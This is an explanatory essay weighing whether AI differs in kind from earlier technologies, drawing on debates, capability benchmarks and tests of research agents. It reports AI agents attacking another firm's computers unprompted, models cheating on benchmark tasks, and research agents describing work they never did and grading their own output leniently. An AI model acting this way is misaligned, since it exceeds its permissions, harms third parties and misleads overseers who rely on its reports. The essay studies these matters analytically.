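# Is AI a fundamentally different technology? The arguments, the record of past warnings, and whose judgement to trust

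## The dispute, and what "fundamentally different" can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do things people use their intelligence to do, such as writing, programming, proving theorems or planning a series of actions. Researchers, economists and politicians disagree about what sort of technology it is. Some see AI as similar to electricity, the computer and the internet, a powerful and disruptive technology that societies will absorb over decades as they absorbed the others. Others think AI, at least in its more advanced forms, differs in kind from all of these, so the history of technology is a poor guide to it. The disagreement is about as old as the field. Veiga (2026), in the Associated Press article *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, recounts that the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would one day be in charge of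 people. Within ten years, the mathematician Norbert Wiener had also warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that people would be unable to stop them.

### The argument in autumn 2026

In September 2026 this academic question became front-page news. Early that month Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, publicly resigned over safety. Coxon put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at 10%, and accused both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of racing to build superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work). Anthropic's chief executive partly agreed with such critics. On 12 September Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable.

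Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, because each better AI is also better at the research that produces the next one. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had attacked another company's computers without anyone asking them to. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. The essay proposes three steps: outside evaluators with something like an employee's access inside each leading company, which Anthropic promised at once; agreed safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries; and an attempt to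 coordinate with authoritarian governments. Companies would go on training models throughout. Amodei also explained that a pause had seemed pointless in 2023 because people could not have learned much about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones of that time.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI responded favourably, but President Donald Trump did not. In a series of posts on Monday 14 September, he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with Trump by telephone that alarm about AI had become excessive.

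Trump's posts contained two arguments that calmer people also make. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that he first likened the fear of AI to warnings about climate change, which he regards as a scam. Such comparisons depend heavily on which past cases a person picks, and the scientific evidence supports the climate warnings. The second argument was about motives. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. That question can also support the warning, because people usually give more credit to a warning that goes against the speaker's interests. Whether this one did is disputed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf concluded that Amodei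 should have less power over the matter, however sincere the concern.

These people's views do not fit neatly on a line from "AI is ordinary" to "AI is unprecedented". Trump denied the danger but insisted that the United States must not lose an AI race with China, which suggests he did not consider AI a minor technology. Amodei described AI as potentially the latest in a long line of technological miracles, and introduced its risks with the phrase "like many technologies before it". His case for treating AI differently rested on the two specific reasons. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, added that the size of the risk depends on how companies build the systems and how societies govern them, so AI does not carry a fixed chance of disaster. By early December OpenAI too had accepted outside evaluators in some form, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #197*. One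 of Amodei's proposals had therefore begun to spread, but the argument over its premises had changed little since September.

### Two camps and three questions

Most of this dispute is about whether AI will do good or harm. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) take up the earlier question of whether AI will transform society at all. The two Georgetown University political scientists describe a camp of "transformationalists", who think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most kinds of intellectual work, is on its way and will change the condition of society. This camp includes both people who long for AGI and people who dread it. The "skeptics" are a looser group who doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations.

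Each camp has a strong and a weak form. Strong transformationalists regard the change as inevitable. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, writing in 1983 and 1993, based this view on accelerating progress, machines that design better machines, and rivalry to have superintelligence first. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that each technology levels off but the next takes over on a steeper curve, so overall progress keeps accelerating. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds the weaker view that the change is likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. The weaker sceptics dispute that progress will keep accelerating. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks that anything subject to competition follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. The strong sceptics doubt that anyone can forecast so far ahead. Fisher and Severini put the economist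 Daron Acemoglu in this group because he deliberately limited an estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years.

On this account, three questions divide the camps. Can intelligence exist outside biology, and would people know it if they had built it? How far ahead can anyone sensibly predict technology? And do inventions make further inventions easier, so that progress accelerates, or do the obstacles grow as fast or faster, so that progress stays steady or stalls? Fisher and Severini hold that science cannot prove an answer to any of them. They conclude that the transformationalists carry a heavy burden of argument, because their case needs favourable answers to all three. They also conclude that historians, philosophers and political theorists belong among the relevant experts.

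This seems right about the distant future but too strong about the near one. On the first question, AI can replace a firm's translators or break into an agency's network whether or not it "really" understands anything. For most social consequences, it is therefore enough to ask what a system can do, which tests can measure. The third question is about rates, and people can check forecasts of rates once the date arrives, as Fisher and Severini's own examples show. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to settle at around 72% of people; in the United States it now stands at about 92%. The historian Henry Adams erred in the other direction, writing in 1909 that technological progress would come to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, which it did not. People could find both errors by waiting, without a philosophy of history.

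One of Fisher and Severini's warnings does not depend on the answers to the three questions. They warn that people who believe AGI is inevitable have a reason to build it before their rivals do, and that if enough of them act on this belief, they help to make it true. Trump's argument about China has this structure, and so does any company's argument that a less careful company would otherwise build AGI first.

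### What the main terms commit people to

The definition of AGI describes what a system can do, but not what people use it for, what it costs, or whether it works reliably for weeks on end. Some writers therefore use a stricter definition. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement of November 2025 by writers from opposite sides of the dispute, defines "strong AGI" as something like humans in the cloud, meaning systems that learn, adapt, handle new situations, work on their own and coordinate with one another at least as well as top humans do, while being faster and cheaper. A system could pass every written examination and still not meet this definition. Much confusion about whether AGI is near or already here comes from people using "AGI" for both the looser and the stricter definition.

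Economists use a different term, general-purpose technology, for a technology that changes a whole economy. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, proposed three criteria for one. It is pervasive, meaning that many industries use it as an input; it has an inherent potential for technical improvement; and it has "innovational complementarities", meaning that improvements in it make research and development more productive in the industries that use it. Better electric motors, for example, made it worth designing new machine tools, which increased factories' demand for still better motors. Their examples were the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) adds the factory system, chemical engineering and the internet.

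AI fits all three criteria fairly well. The criteria concern how a technology spreads through an economy and feeds further invention. They don't cover how fast this happens, whether the technology acts by itself, or whether people can recover from its accidents. A technology could therefore meet all three and still be unlike anything before it, so AI's fit with them is a weaker reply to people who call it unprecedented than sceptics often suggest.

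### Five claims under one phrase

People who call AI fundamentally different may mean that its effects will be larger than those of earlier technologies, or that they will arrive faster. They may also mean that it will replace a wider range of human work, that it acts without human direction, or that it makes irreversible mistakes possible. These are separate claims with separate histories, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. The table gives a rough judgement of whether four earlier technologies already had each property.

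| Property | Printing press | Electricity | Nuclear weapons | Computer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effects on whole societies | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly as a threat | Yes |
| Effects within about a decade | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Replaces a wide range of work | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Acts without human direction | No | No | No | Partly |
| Mistakes nobody can undo | Partly | Rarely | Yes | Partly |

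The size of AI's effects is, by itself, a weak reason to call it fundamentally different. Printing helped carry the Reformation across Europe and gave scientists a common literature, and electricity transformed factories, cities and the working day. If AI turned out to matter more than either, that would be a difference of degree. A historian could still learn something about AI from printing and electricity, as an engineer learns about a large bridge from smaller ones, while allowing for what changes with size.

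Nuclear weapons are the clearest precedent for a technology having fast effects. German chemists discovered fission in December 1938, and less than seven years later a single bomb destroyed Hiroshima and changed what the great powers could risk in war. Electricity was much slower. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, yet around 1920 American factories still got only about half of their mechanical power from electric motors. The difference probably has more to do with how many people had to change their habits than with the physics. One government can build and use a bomb, whereas electric power required thousands of factory owners to rearrange their buildings. So the claim that AI's effects will be fast could be true of some effects and false of others. A cyberattack by AI agents resembles the bomb because few people have to change their habits for it to happen,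 while a rise in the productivity of hospitals resembles the electric motor because many do.

Nuclear weapons hardly matter when we compare the range of work each technology replaced, and the other three each replaced particular kinds. Printing replaced copyists. Electric motors, along with steam and petrol engines, replaced a great deal of muscular work. The electronic computer replaced the people, also called computers, who did calculations by hand, and later many clerks and typists. In every case people kept an advantage in other work and moved to it, often painfully. AGI, unlike any earlier technology, covers most intellectual work at once, including much of the new work that displaced people would otherwise move to. But this is true of AGI by definition, and only evidence can show whether it is true of any actual system outside tests.

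Acting without human direction can mean working unattended or choosing what to do. A thermostat works unattended, and so does a nuclear chain reaction once it has begun, but people decide where the bomb goes. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine and disabled several thousand of them, far more than he had intended. But the program could break in only by the few methods Morris had written into it, and it could not devise a new one when administrators blocked those. An AI agent with a broad goal works out its own intermediate steps, and some of these may be ones its makers never considered and would have forbidden. Earlier computer programs had the beginnings of this ability to choose what to do, but the full form is new.

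That leaves irreversible mistakes. A city can switch off a faulty power line and repair it, and most technologies became safe in roughly this way, through accidents followed by rules. Nuclear war is the well-known exception, since nobody can count on a second attempt after it. Printing and computing have a milder version of the problem, because nobody can recall a text or a stolen database once it has been widely copied. The kind of disaster Veiga describes, in which AI causes an irreversible catastrophe or subjugates humanity, would therefore have a new cause, but earlier technologies also made it possible to do harm that can't be undone.

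Three of the five properties have clear precedents, and the computer shows a partial form of the other two, but no earlier technology has had all five. The combination matters because the precautions that made one property tolerable usually relied on the absence of another. Governments have managed nuclear weapons by keeping them few, guarded and under human command, but they cannot keep a general-purpose technology scarce and guarded while the whole economy uses it. Societies let electricity into every house partly because a bad installation burns down only one house. Neither method would work for a technology as widespread as electricity whose worst accidents were as final as those of nuclear weapons.

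### How a difference of degree becomes one of kind

Sceptics can reply that these are all still differences of degree. Computers already did some mental work, and AI does more of it. Software already behaved in ways its makers did not intend, and agents do so more often. But this reply works only if small changes in a cause always produce small changes in the effect, and they do not; the standard counterexample comes from nuclear physics.

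When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons, each of which may split another nucleus or escape through the surface of the metal. Let k be the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. One fission leads to k more, those lead to k² more, and so on, so the expected total is 1 + k + k² + k³ + … . If k is below 1, this sum equals 1/(1 − k), which gives 2 fissions when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. At k = 1 the formula breaks down, and above 1 the number of fissions grows with every generation until something stops it. Adding metal raises k, because a larger lump has less surface relative to its volume and so loses a smaller share of its neutrons. A bare sphere of uranium-235 reaches k = 1 at about 50 kilograms, which is called its critical mass. The uranium itself is no different at that point, so someone who had studied lumps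 of 10, 20 and 30 kilograms and extended the trend by eye would have expected a larger lump to be somewhat warmer, and would have missed the self-sustaining chain reaction.

Those who expect recursive self-improvement are in effect claiming that AI research has a number like k, which measures how much further improvement each improvement in AI makes possible. Fisher and Severini's third question has the same form. They describe one world where obstacles outgrow innovations and progress stalls, another where the two keep pace, and a third where innovations outgrow obstacles and progress feeds on itself. If AI research is below the threshold, AI that helps to build AI gives only a useful boost, but if it is above, past rates of progress are a poor guide to future ones.

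As Modis argues with S-curves, growth of this sort always ends, but that is little comfort without knowing where the curve will flatten, because the end may come too late to prevent harm. The chain reaction in the Hiroshima bomb stopped when the uranium blew itself apart, after less than 1 of its 64 kilograms had split.

A threshold can also appear without feedback. Suppose machines take over one task after another. While people are still better at some valuable tasks, displaced workers can move to those, and going from 60% of tasks to 61% is a small change. The last few per cent are different because after them workers have no tasks left to move to. The writers in Asterisk, including the sceptics, agree on this. Before strong AGI, people who lose a task to a machine will probably be able to switch to another, but strong AGI would by definition be better than people at switching.

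The analogy shows only that calling AI "just more of the same" does not settle whether it is fundamentally different. It does not show that AI has a threshold, or that one is near, since many things grow without ever reaching a critical mass. Those who argue that AI is fundamentally different still need to say what the threshold is and give evidence that AI is approaching it.

### AI as normal technology

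Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, make the best-developed case that AI is not different in kind from earlier technologies in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call a technology normal if, however powerful it is, it changes society at the pace of human institutions and stays under human control. Electricity and the internet both count. They contrast this view with that of utopians and pessimists, who both tend to treat AI as something like a separate species.

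When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI normal technology, they are making a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe current AI as a tool and predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, with the large economic and social effects taking decades. They also argue that people can and should keep control of AI, and should prefer resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and recover, to drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence. A reader can accept one of these claims and reject the next. Someone might agree that AI was an ordinary tool in 2025 but think that it is ceasing to be one, or accept the prediction as the most likely outcome and still want stronger precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that they describe the median outcome and have not tried to attach probabilities. A person who shares Coxon's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction can agree with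 them about the median and be just as worried.

The word "normal" has misled people. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), restating their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explain that they never meant mundane or predictable, and that in an ideal world "AI as Technology" would have been the better title. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) lists what has been normal in this sense: financial bubbles, monopolies that governments have to restrain, lost jobs, a dangerous early period before safety rules catch up, and arms races between attackers and defenders. A crash in AI shares or a wave of layoffs would therefore not count against the thesis, and nor would an impressive new model.

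Narayanan and Kapoor deny the claim about speed more plainly than the other four. Inventing a method, turning it into products and getting organisations to change how they work each take time, and they expect the slowest of these steps to determine how quickly AI has its effects. But they agree in the Asterisk statement that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet, and that in the long run it could automate most cognitive tasks, as the industrial revolution automated most physical ones.

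On the range of work AI will affect, Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take over existing tasks and change jobs, with people spending more and more of their work directing and checking AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan writes, "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same." As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes them, Narayanan and Kapoor also divide intelligence into capability and power, roughly what a system can do and how much it can change in the world. People can build a very capable system and give it little power, so Narayanan and Kapoor call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

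They reject the claim that AI will act without human direction for the same reason, and they think people should keep control as well as that they will. In Asterisk they agree that current systems are not reliably aligned with human values, that developers should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that no AI should have autonomous control over critical systems. On irreversible mistakes, they do not rule out catastrophe. The slides describe the world's preparations as unfinished but "on track", and the essay argues that drastic measures would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

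Critics have attacked the thesis on several points. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that in an interview Narayanan foresaw AI systems to which chief executives could hand over most of the big decisions in running a company. Such systems would seem to need something very like human general intelligence, which would make "normal" a strange word for them. This is a good objection to the label, but a weaker one to the claim that humans would still have the authority to accept or refuse the systems' advice. OpenAI's agents carried out their July attack while the company was still testing them, which is also a problem for the restated core of the thesis, that AI's risks arise when people deploy it and not when they develop it.

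The deepest disagreement is about self-improvement. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence, argues that AI will probably enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within 2 to 10 years and emerge able to do things that Narayanan and Kapoor assume it cannot. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system, in the need for real-world data, permission and other people's cooperation, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. They think these limits will make each round of improvement lead to a smaller one, so that the process dies out.

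In the Asterisk statement, they agree that the normal-technology view will have failed or lost its use if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the decade after 2025. They also concede that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrives. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether a fundamentally different technology is coming soon, and by what route, than about what one would look like.

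Sorting the claims leaves three questions open. The first is whether the arguments for a difference succeed, especially those about rapid gains in capability, AI that builds better AI, and systems that choose how to reach a goal. The second, raised by Trump's comparison with earlier alarms, is what the record of past warnings shows, and in particular how many of the feared disasters people prevented. The third is whom to trust when the people who know the systems best also profit from them, and those who study their effects from outside may be slower to see what has changed.

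## The argument from rapid capability gains

The usual case for AI being fundamentally different starts from how fast AI systems are improving. People often make it by showing a steep graph and leaving the rest to the listener. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. AI capabilities are rising very fast.
2. The rise will continue.
3. If it continues, AI will match humans across most intellectual work.
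4. A technology that does so differs in kind from all earlier ones.

If all four are true, AI will be unlike any earlier technology, at least once it gets that far. "Capability" here means what a system can do in tests, not what people use it for or what effect it has.

Vinge and Kurzweil made roughly this argument decades ago, based on the growth of computing power. The current version relies on a graph from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called the underlying test the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI, and an engineer at Google DeepMind described it as many people's introduction to the case that AI will matter a great deal. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit the graph with helping to start the campaign for a slowdown,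 whose supporters include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

### How fast capabilities are rising

METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in human working time. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and defines each task's length as the average time of their successful attempts. It then has each AI system try the same tasks several times and fits a curve giving the system's chance of success at any task length. The system's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

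A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks would take a person, not how long the system works alone. AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster. The chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

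GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. In November 2026, METR published new measurements that include much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase per year. From 2019 through 2025, it doubled a little less than twice a year.

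The recent figures are rough. METR has few very long tasks and often has to estimate how long a person would need for them, so the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The result can also depend heavily on how testers score runs in which the model cheated. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, counting those runs as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

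Doublings in task length may also not all represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This makes some of the early progress on the graph less impressive, but it applies less to the latest progress, which was on tasks longer than 30 minutes.

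The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses a different difficulty, which is that any single test stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests by estimating a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and slope α for each test. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, the model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

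A model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes as the gap between them grows. Epoch fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The latest record is 174, for Claude Fable 5.2, which Epoch AI reported in its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* in November 2026. On a test of difficulty 150, where GPT-5 should score 50%, the formula gives Fable 5.2 an expected score of 87% if the slope is 0.08 and over 99% if it is 0.21. Both slopes come from real tests. Fable 5.2 came out 15 months after GPT-5, so the gain of 24 points is about 19 points a year. Epoch had earlier estimated the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year.

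The index has risen roughly linearly, though the slope has steepened, while METR's horizons have risen exponentially. The two trends are compatible. METR models the log-odds of success as a − b·log₂(t), where a is the system's ability, t is the length of the task, and b is a constant if all systems share one slope. Success is 50% likely when this expression is zero, so the horizon is 2^(a/b), and it doubles each time a goes up by b. Steady gains in ability therefore appear as exponential growth in hours. Whether AI progress is exponential depends on the unit used to measure it.

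The sharpest rise of 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments in which the player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March with the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% on the standard test setup, according to figures Mowshowitz collected in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but only the standard scores allow a fair comparison between companies. The 30-point gap between Astra's two scores shows how much a measured capability can depend on the software around the model.

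Open problems in mathematics remove the suspicion that a model saw a test's answers, or something close to them, during training, because nobody had the answers. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). In November Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, adds that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

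The first premise therefore holds, at least in some fields. Epoch AI also looked for acceleration in several measures of progress and found it in three, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch notes that computers can easily check answers in both fields, and warns that progress on harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up in the same way.

### Exponential curves and S-curves

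A quantity grows exponentially when its growth is proportional to its size, so that it doubles in equal periods. An S-curve starts in the same way but has a ceiling. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the rate of growth is

r · y · (1 − y/L),

where y is the present size, L is the ceiling and r is a constant. While y is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and the ceiling has almost no effect. Growth slows noticeably only when y has used up a good part of the room available. The table follows three quantities that all start at 1 and at first double once per period.

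| Periods elapsed | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

The three columns are nearly the same after four periods, but after ten the largest is eleven times the smallest. After six, 64 is only 1.6 times 39, while the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 spanned a factor of 12, so one such measurement could not show which column AI is in. METR gives this as one reason for not fitting an S-curve to its data, because with only the early part of the curve, tiny changes in the measurements lead to wildly different ceilings. METR has also seen no sign of the growth slowing.

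Modis's failed forecast that internet use would level off at 72% shows the risk of fitting a ceiling anyway. The curve was probably a fair description of the internet in the early 2000s, when going online meant owning a computer and paying for a home connection. Smartphones then raised the ceiling by making it cheaper and easier to go online.

Kurzweil would say that ceilings generally do move, because a new technology takes over as progress in each old one slows. According to Fisher and Severini, he extends this pattern, which he calls the "Law of Accelerating Returns", back to the formation of the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and forward to a fusion of human and artificial intelligence in the mid-2040s. The extension back to the Big Bang is weak evidence because somebody has to choose which events count as milestones. People also know recent history in more detail than ancient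 history, so the gaps between milestones tend to shrink toward the present whatever the true rate of change.

Kurzweil's narrower claim, about one technology succeeding another, fits computer hardware for most of the twentieth century but not airliners. Airliners became several times faster between the 1920s and about 1960, and most have cruised at around 900 kilometres an hour ever since. Concorde was a faster successor, but it cost too much to run and airlines retired it in 2003. Henry Adams's forecast of near-infinite progress had a similar problem, because he based it on the rate at which coal extraction was doubling, and extraction did not keep growing that fast.

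AI has had at least one handover of the kind Kurzweil describes. For years most of the improvement came from training larger models on more text. From 2024 developers added heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success, and progress sped up. A graph of past progress can't show whether another method will be ready when gains from this one slow. The growth has also depended on rapidly increasing spending on chips and electricity, which can't multiply indefinitely.

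However, the second premise only requires growth to last long enough for the third to apply. Suppose the horizon is now 40 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months. It would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in another 20 months. At two doublings a year, the same gain would take just under three years. Growth could hit a ceiling before then, but anyone who expects that needs a reason beyond the fact that all curves flatten eventually, and forecasters who expected slower gains have recently done badly. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a horizon of 24 hours, and by March she judged it much too low. Growth seems more likely than not to continue for another year or two, but the past trend is weak evidence of what will happen after that.

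### From test results to most intellectual work

The third premise depends on what psychologists call construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what people use it to measure. A spelling test is a poor measure of literary talent, so a child whose spelling doubles in accuracy each year isn't on course to write a great novel. Rising AI test scores could mislead in the same way. Inferring the premise from them requires assuming that whatever is improving on the tests is also what most intellectual work requires.

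METR itself is cautious about this. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score, and its human testers start each task with as little context as a new employee would have. Most jobs depend on knowing the background, dealing with other people and meeting unwritten standards. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when their work is judged holistically instead of automatically.

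A plausible reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning needs a grade for every attempt. Developers can get millions of grades cheaply when a program can run the code or check the proof. Nobody can do that for the choice of a research direction, which may take years to judge and may still leave experts disagreeing. So the method behind much of the recent progress works best on the kinds of task that are easiest to put in a test, and it is quite possible for scores to rise faster than general ability.

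Even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits this pattern. Bernhard Riemann had posed the question, 167 years of mathematics had established that it was worth answering, and Lean could confirm the answer. The proof clearly required new ideas, so it is strong evidence against the view that AI can only recombine what people have already done. But it is still unclear how well AI does when it has to judge for itself whether a question is good or an answer is finished.

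Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this directly in the summer of 2026 as part of a project called CRUX. They found two teams with unpublished AI research papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model have changed in character. Kirgis and colleagues gave each paper's central question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and open access to the web. Each team, which had spent months on its question, then reviewed the agent's paper as it would a submission to a leading conference.

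They rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help, which most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had not expected. The agents' first ideas also resembled the human authors' own, but they abandoned those ideas after testing them on small, artificial datasets, and presented the failures as findings. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after 5. Both agents used less than half of their budget for model use.

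The agents in this test could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and those reviewers found many of the same faults that the human experts later did. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. The reviews are especially relevant to the third premise because, if AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts for reinforcement learning, and open-ended research would become more like programming. But both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as discerning. Kirgis and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the AI reviewers were discerning or would have rejected any paper.

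The evidence has limits. There were only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Several of the researchers, including Narayanan and Kapoor, had already argued publicly that AI is a normal technology. But their collaborators' median estimate beforehand was that the agents had a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance, and a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way. The more serious problem is that companies have since released several stronger models.

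Newer tests reach similar results. In October Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave nine agents 15 research directions each, most of them from scientists at US national laboratories, and told the agents what conditions a successful paper had to meet. None of the 135 papers met them all. The grader, itself an AI system (GPT-6 Astra), found breaches of basic integrity in 114 of them, such as descriptions of work the agent had never done. The test was strict, because a paper failed if it missed a single condition. Someone with a 95% chance of meeting each of 50 independent conditions would meet all of them only 8% of the time. There are signs of progress, though. GPT-5.6 Sol passed the integrity check on 6 of its 15 papers and the newer GPT-6 Astra on 11, although GPT-6 Astra may have been a lenient judge of its own work.

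Another October experiment, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), let the agent choose the question as well. Two AI reviewers rated the five resulting papers high on correctness and low on novelty and clarity. They judged most of the papers good enough for a workshop, a lesser venue for early work, but none clearly good enough for a main conference.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's own November update, which added tasks that call for judgement. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real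 work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's everyday work, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

People disagree about whether this gap is a delay or a barrier. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of task, and plan to repeat the CRUX tests with better models. The case for a delay rests on METR's finding of exponential growth in other fields too, from different starting points. If horizons in some field are a hundred times shorter than in software but double just as fast, that field is less than seven doublings behind, or about two years at the current pace. A thousandfold gap would mean a delay of about three years. But if horizons in that field double more slowly, or progress depends on feedback nobody knows how to supply,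 the gap could last for decades.

There isn't yet a series of open-ended tests, repeated over several generations of models, that would decide between these. The third premise is therefore much less secure than the first. It does have some evidence behind it, since models in 2023 were very bad at many of the engineering tasks that agents in 2026 handled without help.

### Why speed is not a difference in kind

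Suppose the first three premises are true. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, defends something close to the fourth. According to the paper, every earlier technology complemented human thinking by giving people better tools, whereas AI emulates the thinking and can act on the world itself. If so, electricity is the wrong comparison, however slowly AI spreads. The claim about earlier technologies is overstated, because electronic computers replaced the people who calculated by hand. The claim about AI is more promising, but it has nothing to do with speed.

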